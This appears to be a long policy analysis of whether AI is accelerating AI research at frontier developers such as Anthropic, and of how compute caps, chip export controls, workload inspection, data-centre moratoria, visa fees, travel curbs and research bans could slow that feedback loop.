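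The result depends on which models are included. Anthropic had earlier reported a figure of 1.7 in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR got a higher one because it added newer, unreleased models. The case for a sustained acceleration is weaker with public models alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the acceleration is real, concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that those models could show a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos and no other change of pace.

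METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speedup. It roughly estimated that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, this means AI contributed 0.72 of the 0.9 added to Anthropic's earlier pace of 1. Without that extra help, Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI made its research roughly 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

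Employees gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and because one person's productivity is not the same as the company's. METR (2026) raised similar concerns in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, criticising the company for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

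METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and much of the other evidence, so readers can't check the reasoning. METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Even with full access, METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how the evidence fitted together.

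### Other explanations for the speed-up

METR itself raised some of the main doubts. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, such as well-specified coding problems, and AI may be improving more slowly at other tasks. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. METR thought its estimate could be too low for the future if companies automate more of their research.

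A new technique can speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of an acceleration in three of four measures, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This is a good reason not to attribute every acceleration to AI doing research. But reasoning models don't explain METR's result very well, because they first appeared in 2024, so their early gains fell within the slower period METR used for comparison.

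METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but growth in inference compute is a separate objection and harder to dismiss. If Anthropic ran many more copies of Claude on research, or let each copy work longer, research could speed up even if the models were no better at it. That speed-up would still count as AI's contribution, but the company would have to keep buying or reassigning chips to repeat it, so it would not be self-sustaining in the sense that Cunningham and colleagues use. Models can also score higher on some benchmarks when they get more compute for each answer, which would raise the index without any improvement in training.

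About 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A regulator would need to know how that number had changed over time, and how much computing power the agents used, to separate the effect of better models from that of more agents.

Researchers also disagree about how much a company speeds up when its individual staff work faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April, estimated that making staff four times as fast would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast. Its best guess was that staff were actually about 1.55 times as fast at that time. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) gave a higher estimate. Anthropic had said its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and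 Kwa calculated that this implied each researcher's effective output had more than doubled. He assumed the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and noted that others at METR disagreed with him.

METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That makes it less likely that METR found acceleration because it expected to, but the doubts about the index and the period of comparison remain.

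### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic's own estimates of how much AI speeds up its research have risen over a few months. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September, the documentation for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and the Haiku 5.5 figure was 1.7. Part of this rise may come only from adding newer models to the calculation. METR saw both the public August report and a private version, and thought the public one understated the acceleration at the time, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

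Anthropic's safety policy defines a "dramatic acceleration" as progress becoming twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought after reading her colleagues' report that Anthropic had probably passed that threshold. Whether it has depends on the comparison, because the company's progress is nearly twice as fast as in the earlier period but perhaps only 1.6 times as fast as it would be today without the extra help from AI.

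The 26 percent of research work that Claude "led" in August measures how the work was divided, not its speed. Anthropic rates each area of research from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for full autonomy. Level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", means Claude can do most of a task from a brief instruction. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, but no area had reached level 5. Business Today also reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work received about 6 percent of the company's R&D compute in one week of July. A delay in capability research would help more if some of the computing power it freed went to safety.

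When METR's report came out, Sam McCandlish promised that in the following weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace, including where it stood relative to its safety policy.

### What a 1.9-fold speed-up says about k

METR measured how fast Anthropic is moving. A single speed-up is compatible with any value of k, the ratio of each generation's length to the previous one's. Anthropic could have moved permanently from one steady pace to a faster one, in which case k is now about 1. The pace could still be rising with each model, which would put k below 1. Or AI could have given a large one-off boost by taking over routine coding, with progress then slowing because the remaining work is harder to automate, which would put k above 1.

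To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to know the length of several successive generations and the size of the gain in each. According to METR's report, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October, or roughly one every month or two. If each model had helped substantially to build the next, generations would already be shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants companies to wait, and his rule would more than double their length. But training runs can overlap, so the time between finished models may be much shorter than the time one model needs to influence another.

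A government can choose between a percentage slowdown and a fixed wait without knowing k. If the first generation takes 180 days, a 60-day wait per generation roughly doubles the time for ten generations when k is 0.7, adds a third when k is 1, and adds about 13 percent when k is 1.2. The 10 percent slowdown adds 10 percent in every case. The wait therefore slows progress most if self-improvement turns out to be fast, and relatively little if it turns out to be slow, provided that companies can't avoid the wait by making larger jumps or improving existing models.

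Ord suggests requiring frontier developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models practise on problems with checkable answers. If generations became longer while the gain in each one grew, the regulator would know that companies were saving up improvements between waits. The reported times would reveal much less about a company's methods than the evidence Anthropic redacted.

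## Whether limits on computing power slow AI research

A limit on computing power restricts the research that leads to a new model, while a waiting period holds back the finished model. Governments can also count chips more easily than ideas. How much such a limit slows research depends on whether AI researchers can replace experiments with thought.

Suppose a company has enough chips to test 100 ideas a month for improving its training methods. A million automated researchers could propose far more, but if only a test can show which ideas work, the company still learns about only 100 a month. Economists would call experiments and research labour complements in this case, because more of one is of little use without more of the other. If the automated researchers could instead reject most bad ideas by reasoning, or test them on models a hundredth of the size, they could make up for missing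 chips. Experiments and research labour would then be substitutes, and a limit on experiments would slow research much less.

### What halving computing power would do

Suppose the pace of software progress is proportional to R&D compute raised to the power 0.5. Halving R&D compute then multiplies the pace by 0.5^0.5, or about 0.71, so progress is about 29 percent slower. To halve the pace, a government would have to cut R&D compute by three-quarters. The higher the exponent, the more a given cut slows progress.

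| Exponent | Slowdown from halving R&D compute | Time for a year's progress | Cut needed to halve the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 21% | 15 months | 88% |
| 1/2 | 29% | 17 months | 75% |
| 2/3 | 37% | 19 months | 65% |

The highest exponent is estimated from company spending. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its research budget efficiently, each input's share of the budget equals its exponent, the percentage by which research effort rises when the company gets 1 percent more of that input. According to an automatically generated summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), compute's share is about two-thirds.

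Doubling research effort may not double the pace of progress, however, because people or models working in parallel sometimes duplicate each other's work. If doubling effort raised the pace by only 41 percent, the exponent would fall from 2/3 to 1/3. The top row illustrates this adjustment and is not a published estimate.

The table compares a limited company with one whose computing power stays the same, but companies are adding computing power very quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year. If its R&D compute grew at that rate, a cap that froze it would leave the company after a year with a quarter of the R&D compute it would otherwise have had. With an exponent of 0.5, its research would then be half as fast as without the cap.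 A freeze would become stricter than a one-off cut by half after six months.

### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily companies replace researchers with computing power. Their data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Over that decade, computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The more easily a company can replace researchers with computing power, the more it should respond by increasing its computing power per employee.

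The elasticity of substitution measures this response as the percentage by which computing power per employee rises when wages rise 1 percent relative to the price of computing power. Employees and computing power are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At zero, neither can replace the other.

Whitfill and Wu's simplest version gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes researchers and computing power strong substitutes. But a test on a small model may reveal little about how a method works in a large one, so experiments may have to grow along with the best models. Another version therefore replaced computing power with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. The price of such an experiment has risen faster than wages because the models have grown so much. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10,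 which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers without adding large experiments would not speed up research.

The data are too weak to decide between these versions. Companies don't publish their R&D compute, so Whitfill and Wu used a news report about OpenAI's 2024 spending to assume that each company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. This assumption is hard to reconcile with the estimate that only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute that year went to final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for the OLMo 3 family of open models, which strengthens the evidence that experiments take most of the computing power, though it is still limited.

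A wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant. If the true ratio changed, the estimate near zero could be badly wrong, as Whitfill and Wu warn, because it in effect assumes that each company could always run the same number of large experiments. They also had to count all employees rather than only researchers, and to estimate many salaries from sources such as job advertisements.

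Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote Cunningham's paper, which calls their findings inconclusive. It suggests that companies could randomly give research teams different amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. A more recent theoretical paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), models when AI can replace human researchers but leaves bottlenecks in experiments to future work.

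### How fast research could go on today's chips

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, is more doubtful that a shortage of chips would hold research back. Its *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts with an objection to this view, based on evidence from ordinary industry. One study of American manufacturing found an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital. If the same figure applied to AI research, with computing power and labour weighted equally, an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers could speed up software progress only about sixfold. The usual range of economic estimates implies a maximum between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

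Forethought gives several reasons to distrust these numbers. They come from settings in which the ratio of workers to machines varied by about a factor of two, whereas automation could multiply research labour by thousands or more. They measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. AI researchers can also run smaller experiments, an option with no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips.

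A defender of Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate could reply that only experiments near the frontier matter. Forethought answers that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is a good argument against an elasticity of zero. But the number of researchers grew substantially over the same period, which may have partly made up for the decline in experiments, so large experiments could still matter a lot.

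Some evidence suggests that limits on computing power slow AI research. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also need the most computing power to find and validate. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which the efficiency of pretraining improved 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but only 1.5-fold at small scale. They suggest that companies may have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected to have more chips. If so, a lasting cap would give companies a reason to look for methods that suit small models, which would weaken the case for a cap.

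Forethought's best guess is that research on a fixed stock of chips could go at least 30 times as fast as today, and perhaps much faster. It gives a 10 to 40 percent chance of a software-driven explosion despite compute bottlenecks, defined as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year without more hardware. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. The 30-fold estimate relies heavily on the view that a maximum speedup below 10-fold is implausible. That view comes from thinking through what a company could do with abundant thought and asking AI researchers about it, which provides some evidence but not a measurement.

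Computing power could also determine whether AI research accelerates by itself. According to Chan and colleagues in their September paper, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of the returns to research effort range from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI. After full automation, returns above 1 would accelerate progress. If they stayed that high and there were no other obstacles, the pace would rise tenfold in about 18 months. But according to the summary of Ho and Whitfill's post, accounting for compute bottlenecks cuts the returns by about a factor of three, to below 1. Progress on a fixed stock of chips would then gradually fade. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this point mixed.

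### A cap when AI does most of the research

A regulator's cap on computing power could slow AI research a good deal even if Forethought is right that the computing bottleneck still permits a 30-fold speed-up. That figure is the maximum speed-up and doesn't measure how much a cap would slow research.

The two rows below show the effect of halving only the computing power available for experiments, using the same model as Forethought with equal weights for computing power and labour. One row uses an elasticity of 0.83, which corresponds to a maximum speed of about 32 times today's. The other uses Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 2.58.

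| Elasticity of substitution | Slowdown with today's research labour | Slowdown with 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 (weak complements) | 30% | 43% |
| 2.58 (strong substitutes) | 27% | Under 1% |

The two assumptions give nearly the same answer with today's labour, but very different answers once AI has multiplied research labour a thousandfold. If experiments and labour are complements, a cap on experiments slows research more as AI does more of it, and the slowdown approaches 50 percent. If they are substitutes, the cap soon stops mattering.

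The "under 1 percent" result assumes that the cap doesn't affect the AI researchers, but they run on chips too. A cap on all R&D compute, like the one Calero proposes, would halve both the experiments and the AI researchers that a company could run. In Whitfill and Wu's model, once people contribute little of the research effort, this halves that effort whatever the elasticity. The pace of progress then falls by half if it is proportional to effort, or by 29 percent if it is proportional to the square root of effort.

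A broad cap would slow automated research even if thought can replace experiments. The elasticity, which measures how easily that replacement happens, mainly determines whether research can keep accelerating under the cap as better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. If it can, the cap only delays progress.

The effect of a cap on research compute therefore depends heavily on how the cap defines research. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, a figure Cunningham and colleagues quote. The share was presumably very small to begin with. But a cap that counted only training runs and experiments would not cover this use, and companies could move more of their chips into it.

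A tight cap might also weaken the feedback itself. Burtsev notes that a shortage of capacity to run experiments can reduce the share of AI's help that reaches the next model. That share is part of R, his reproduction number for AI improvements, so R might fall below 1 at a company whose AI researchers produced far more ideas than it could test.

### When extra chips would sit idle

Even a broad cap might do very little if companies cannot use more researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that most models of automated research assume a company can always use more. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks this is implausible. A robot factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers it hired, because they would have to find, install and test improvements,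 probably several times over.

Some calculations in AI research have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so more chips let a company run more experiments at once without finishing any single experiment sooner. A million AI systems doing research would also need to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine their findings. Copies of one model also tend to share its blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

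Trammell calls the tools that let researchers work together "parallelization technology". Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of agents is an example. If these tools improve as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the usual forecasts of an explosion still hold. If they improve more slowly than that, but still faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support steady growth, automation may raise the rate of progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell doesn't estimate which outcome is most likely, and he says hardly anyone has studied the question. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to see when extra agents stop helping.

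A regulator could therefore cut a company's computing power substantially without slowing its research. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 300,000 AI researchers but can coordinate only 100,000. A cap that halves its computing power leaves enough for 150,000, so its research doesn't slow. A further cut, to 50,000, would slow it sharply. The same cap would also restrict the company more once it learned to coordinate larger teams, so a cap could have almost no visible effect for a year and then become severe without any change in the rule.

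### American export controls on chips

American controls on exporting AI chips to China are the largest restriction on computing power so far. They are only a rough test of what a cap would do, because they limit a whole country's supply rather than any company's research.

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export chips that exceeded thresholds for both computing speed and the speed at which chips exchange data. The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the leading chips for AI. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly but computed about as fast. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023, the department extended the licence requirement to the A800 and H800.

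Nvidia then designed the H20, which has only about a seventh of the H100's computing speed but slightly faster memory. Fast memory matters most for running a finished model, which is what a company does when it uses automated researchers. So the revised thresholds blocked the best chips for training but allowed one that was quite good for AI-led research.

In 2025 the policy changed direction several times. The Trump administration stopped unlicensed sales of the H20 in April, said in July that it would grant licences, and in August agreed to do so in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which computes more than six times as fast as the H20, in return for 25 percent. The Commerce Department began reviewing H200 exports case by case in January 2026. Chinese officials had meanwhile discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips,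 partly to help domestic suppliers, so American rules were no longer the only reason for a shortage.

Many chips also reached China illegally. A 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, co-written by Tim Fist, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little the American government knew about where chips went after the first sale. Chinese companies could also rent controlled chips in data centres abroad, which the rules on shipping hardware generally did not prevent.

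Chinese developers have nevertheless described a shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. In December 2025, DeepSeek reported that its V3.2 model trailed leading American models in knowledge of the world because the company had used less computing power to train it. Justin Lin, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that OpenAI devoted a great deal of computing power to next-generation research, while his own team used most of its supply to serve customers. Lin's account suggests that a general shortage of chips can reduce research in particular.

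It is much harder to say how much the controls slowed Chinese research. Nobody can observe the same companies without the controls, and stockpiles, smuggling and rented chips all weakened their effect. With an exponent of 0.5, a developer with a tenth of its rival's R&D compute would make software progress only about a third as fast by its own efforts. But Chinese developers can also read published research and learn from the outputs of American models, so the gap between the best Chinese and American models doesn't test that prediction. Most of the evidence from 2024 and 2025 also predates the H200 decision, so it may overstate the effect of the current, looser American rules.

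The controls show that a government can make chips scarce for a determined buyer without cutting off the supply. They also show that a company can design around thresholds based on technical specifications. Nvidia designed a new product to fit under each one, and the department took a year to respond the first time.

### What an inspector can verify

The Commerce Department tried to control chips at the point of sale. A government that wanted to slow research at home could also limit data centres, particular jobs running on the chips, or a company's total chip use as shown in its records. Inspectors could check something different in each case.

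| Where the limit applies | What an inspector can check | What is hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | How many chips of each type a maker ships, and to whom | Resale, smuggling and use after delivery |
| Data centres | Installed chips, electricity use and rough total capacity | Whether the chips do research or serve customers |
| Workloads | From logs, which program ran, on how many chips and for how long | Whether the logs are complete, and what the job was for |
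| Company accounts | Spending on chips, cloud services and staff | How much computing the money bought, and how the company used it |

Chip sales are the easiest to count, since Nvidia supplies most of the market and a handful of factories make the most advanced chips. After the sale, a trusted computer could check roughly where a chip was by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. This would help to catch smugglers, but it wouldn't reveal what a chip in an approved building was calculating.

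A large data centre is hard to hide, and its power supply limits how many chips it can run. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, a 100-megawatt site can run roughly 70,000 of them. Chan and colleagues propose more oversight of data centres where AI does research, and say governments should develop options for pausing specific research workloads there. Pausing one workload would do far less damage than shutting down the whole data centre, but it requires identifying the right workload first.

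An inspector needs the company's logs for this, and a way to test them. The company might have to save records of each large job, including copies of the model at regular intervals. The inspector could then pick a short stretch at random, repeat the calculation on a trusted machine, and compare the results. A company that had invented its records would probably fail one of the first few tests. The tests can't detect a job that the company never logged, so the inspector must also check that the logged jobs account for all the chips. The method works better for training than for AI-led research, because confirming that a model produced certain text doesn't reveal whether the text was for a customer or for the next model.

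Company accounts are useful mainly as a cross-check. Outsiders can already estimate a company's total spending, as Epoch AI has done for Anthropic, and Cunningham and colleagues mention analysts' estimates of R&D compute spending, based on public filings. A listed company also has auditors and can face penalties for false statements. But a limit set in dollars would loosen over time, because a billion dollars buys more computing power each year, and a company's total spending is little guide to its research.

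The limits that are easiest to verify are generally the least precise, because a company that loses a fifth of its chips can choose which activity to cut. If it had been using 40 percent for research and 60 percent for customers, it could keep all its research going by cutting the customers' share by a third. It may well do that and accept the lost revenue if it expects automated research to decide who wins the market. Lin described the opposite choice at Alibaba, where customers came before research, so a regulator couldn't safely assume either. To slow research in particular, a limit on sales or buildings would also need some check on workloads.

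### Moratoria and local ballot measures

Bans on new data centres are among the least precise limits on computing power. They leave every existing chip available for research, and they affect hospitals and banks as well as AI developers. Calero includes these bans among the measures whose drawbacks make them unattractive by themselves, along with taxes on tokens (the units of text that models process) and six-month pauses in training.

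Moratoria could still slow research somewhat if they were widespread. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. If moratoria stretched the doubling time to 14 months, capacity after 14 months would be twice today's level instead of four times. Research companies would then have half the computing power they otherwise would, provided their share stayed the same. If progress scales with computing power raised to an exponent of 0.5, it would be 29 percent slower by then. The effect would be small at first, because developers would still be opening sites already under construction.

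Local opposition has so far been much patchier. It led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and cancellations over three years came to $85 billion, according to Economist figures quoted by Cunningham and colleagues. That is about two years of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at its current rate. But a developer that loses a site in one county can often build in another, so AI companies lose less computing power than the cancellations suggest.

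The same is true of the 33 or so local restrictions that voters approved in November. Each applies only within its own area, and most of the voters had local worries, so moving a data centre to a less crowded grid would satisfy many of them without slowing AI research. The restrictions would matter more if they spread to most of the places with spare power and good network connections, which are the hardest for developers to replace. Even then, they would make chips scarcer for everyone, and the companies with the most to gain from automated research could probably outbid other users for the remaining chips.

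## Whether limits on researchers still matter

AI research needs people as well as chips, and governments can restrict people by different means. A government can refuse researchers visas or charge heavily for them, and it can stop researchers from travelling or working for foreign employers. It can let companies enforce non-compete agreements. It can also forbid some kinds of research or the publication of the results. How much these limits slow AI self-improvement depends on how easily a company can replace the people it loses with staff abroad or with AI.

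### A small and expensive workforce

Tom Davidson guesses that fewer than a hundred top people account for the biggest innovations, but many more can do useful work at the frontier. MIRI's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), puts the number with the necessary skills at "likely only thousands or tens of thousands". Both figures are rough, but a government could keep track of even the larger group.

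The $100 million signing bonuses that Meta reportedly offered in 2025 suggest that companies consider the best researchers very hard to replace, and that a modest charge would not discourage a company from hiring someone it badly wanted. A $100,000 fee is a thousandth of such a bonus. These bonuses are a poor guide to ordinary pay, but even for a researcher who earns $1 million a year and stays for three years, the fee would equal about 3 percent of their pay over that time.

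### The $100,000 visa fee

The United States has tried a fee of that size. In September 2025, President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 with certain new petitions for H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreign workers for a few years. The usual fee is $2,000 to $5,000, according to The Korea Times' *Trump extends push for $100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026). The order mainly affected workers outside the country. It exempted renewals and foreign students already in the country, who receive many of the new visas.

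Only 85 employers had paid the $100,000 H-1B fee by mid-February 2026, according to Financial Express' *Trump’s $100K H1B fee backfires with $20M loss as firms pivot*. The government received $8.5 million from them but collected about $28 million less in ordinary fees. Between 21 September 2025 and 24 May 2026, initial petitions for workers abroad were 91.2 percent lower than in the same period a year earlier, according to government data reported in Financial Express' *H-1B $100,000 fee hits TCS, Infosys as consular petitions fall 91%*.

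Most of that fall came from outsourcing companies. The table shows how many workers five employers registered for the annual visa lottery before and after the fee, and how much each had relied on hiring from abroad.

| Employer | Registrations, fiscal 2026 | Registrations, fiscal 2027 | Change | Share of new petitions for workers abroad, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infosys | 8,886 | 759 | −91% | 89% |
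| Tata Consultancy Services | 5,955 | 284 | −95% | 86% |
| Microsoft | 3,640 | 2,481 | −32% | 47% |
| Amazon Web Services | 1,236 | 892 | −28% | 12% |
| Apple | 2,705 | 2,265 | −16% | 39% |

The fee may explain little of even the smaller falls. The Department of Homeland Security also replaced the random lottery with one that favours higher wages, and Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (2026) attributes a drop of nearly 40 percent in registrations to that change. Together, the fee and the new lottery may have helped AI developers. The annual cap stayed at roughly 85,000 visas, so a company that pays its researchers very well faced fewer competitors in a lottery that favoured it.

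The Harvard economist George Borjas estimated in February 2026 that employers would pay a one-time fee of $118,000 to $264,000 without hiring many fewer people. Employers could avoid the fee by hiring someone already in the country, so the collapse in petitions, which seems to contradict his estimate, mostly reflects how easily they could do that. It is poor evidence of what a company would pay for a researcher when only a hundred people in the world can do the job.

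A federal court in Massachusetts struck down the implementation of the $100,000 H-1B fee in June 2026. At the end of September, a judge in California blocked the fee again, along with Trump's extension of it to September 2027. By late October, the government had begun approving some petitions without the payment while it appealed, according to Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump's $100,000 fee*.

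A second proposal would affect AI developers more. In August, DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed charging $103,265 for every petition under the annual cap, including those for foreign students whom companies hire straight from American universities. A leading researcher might still qualify for an O-1 visa, which is for people of "extraordinary ability" and is subject to neither fee.

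### Researchers who work from somewhere else

A company that can't bring a researcher to California can often employ the same person in Toronto or Bangalore. Britta Glennon, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, found that after the H-1B cap fell sharply in 2004, American multinationals hired more people at their foreign offices, particularly in Canada, India and China. The most international companies added nearly one job abroad for every visa they failed to get, and the average company added less than half as many.

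Her data cover multinationals in general, and frontier developers may behave differently. But The Korea Times reported that Alphabet, Google's parent, has moved to expand in India since the United States changed how it screens visa applicants. Researchers at a foreign office can use the same models and chips over the internet, so a fee that moves them abroad would do little to slow the company's research. The fee might slow research a little if the best ideas come from people who work side by side.

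### Limits on travel and on changing jobs

China, by contrast, restricts who can leave. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. Officials choose people for their importance to the country, regardless of seniority or employer, according to the report as carried by The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. By late September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Separate rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people whom the authorities consider a danger to industrial or technological security. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and it is unclear how many people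 the restrictions cover.

The Chinese government wants to protect its technology and catch up with the United States, so it doesn't intend to slow its own research. The rules may even speed it up by keeping people at DeepSeek who would otherwise have left. They could also slow American companies that would have hired those people. But ambitious engineers may respond by leaving earlier in their careers, before anyone puts them on the list.

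The United States has also restricted Americans' work for foreign companies. Its October 2022 chip controls required Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, and equipment suppliers soon withdrew staff. Such a rule can deprive a rival of expertise within days, but it does not reduce total research much, because the engineers can work for someone else.

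Non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a competitor for a set period, could take researchers out of the field for a while. If 5 percent of researchers changed employers each year and each had to wait six months, the field would lose 2.5 percent of its research time, and useful methods would spread more slowly between companies. California, where most of the leading American developers have their headquarters, does not enforce nearly all such agreements, so Congress would have to override state law. Researchers might also respond by staying with their current employers, in which case the field would lose almost no research time.

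### MIRI's ban on research

A government could instead let researchers live and work where they like but ban some kinds of research. Scher and colleagues think an agreement to prevent superintelligence has to include such a ban, because efficiency gains would otherwise make its limits on training compute outdated. They cite an estimate that efficiency triples each year, and that the transformer architecture used in today's language models alone improved it about sevenfold.

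The draft restricts research that would significantly improve general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the computing power it needs. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on ways to train models across scattered, unmonitored sites. An international body would classify this research as "controlled" or "prohibited". Governments would monitor controlled research, and nobody in a member country could carry out, fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain legal if it didn't advance AI's general abilities. An earlier version, Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It*, was broader and covered all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

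Close monitoring of researchers is conceivable only because the workforce is so small. Each country would need an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had done restricted work, and auditors from both countries would be stationed in high-risk organisations. Governments would also track where former AI researchers work.

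Two people with a whiteboard could still work out a better training method, and an interviewer would have little chance of discovering it. They would have more trouble using it, because inspectors would check that the training runs still allowed used only approved methods, and the draft's chip limits would leave the two researchers little computing power for secret tests. The research ban would therefore be much weaker without chip monitoring.

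The historical precedents are mixed. From 1994, an international centre helped keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work, and MIRI's researchers suggest that similar incentives could complement penalties. Biologists at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out some especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Some AI researchers might cooperate too, judging by the employees' letter on pacing, though its signatories did not ask for a ban on research. By contrast, the United States controlled cryptography as a munition until 1996, yet strong encryption spread around the world.

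A ban would also restrict scientific freedom. Under a 1946 American law, some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government sued The Progressive, which planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule, so whether the law is constitutional remains unsettled. In 1996 a federal judge held that computer source code is protected speech. A law against publishing or teaching AI methods would face the same constitutional challenge.

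Researchers would also have trouble knowing what was legal, since they can't predict everything an experiment will reveal. Someone working on medical images might find a technique that makes every kind of model cheaper to train. The draft includes a secure way to report such accidental discoveries, but a cautious university might avoid the whole area. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and defend it only as necessary to prevent something worse.

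Restricting publication alone would be milder. It would have little effect on the feedback loop inside a company, which can use its own discoveries without publishing them, but it could matter more between companies. In the earlier example from Burtsev's model, two companies had a reproduction number of 1.1 only because they used each other's ideas and tools. If they could learn nothing from each other, the number would fall to 0.7 and improvements would stop reinforcing themselves. In practice, staff who change jobs would carry many of the ideas with them.

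### Losing a tenth of the researchers

Suppose a company loses 100 of its 1,000 researchers because of a visa rule or a ban. If every result needs some of a researcher's time, for example to choose the experiment and judge whether it worked, the company gets about 10 percent fewer results. This remains true even if AI makes everyone ten times as productive. If each researcher then produces ten results, the company gets 9,000 instead of 10,000.

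Now suppose AI can do everything the researchers do, and the company's AI systems already do as much work as 9,000 people. Losing 100 people reduces the total workforce from the equivalent of 10,000 people to 9,900, or by 1 percent.

| People's share of the research work | Output lost if every result needs people | Output lost if AI can replace them |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% |
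| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.1% |

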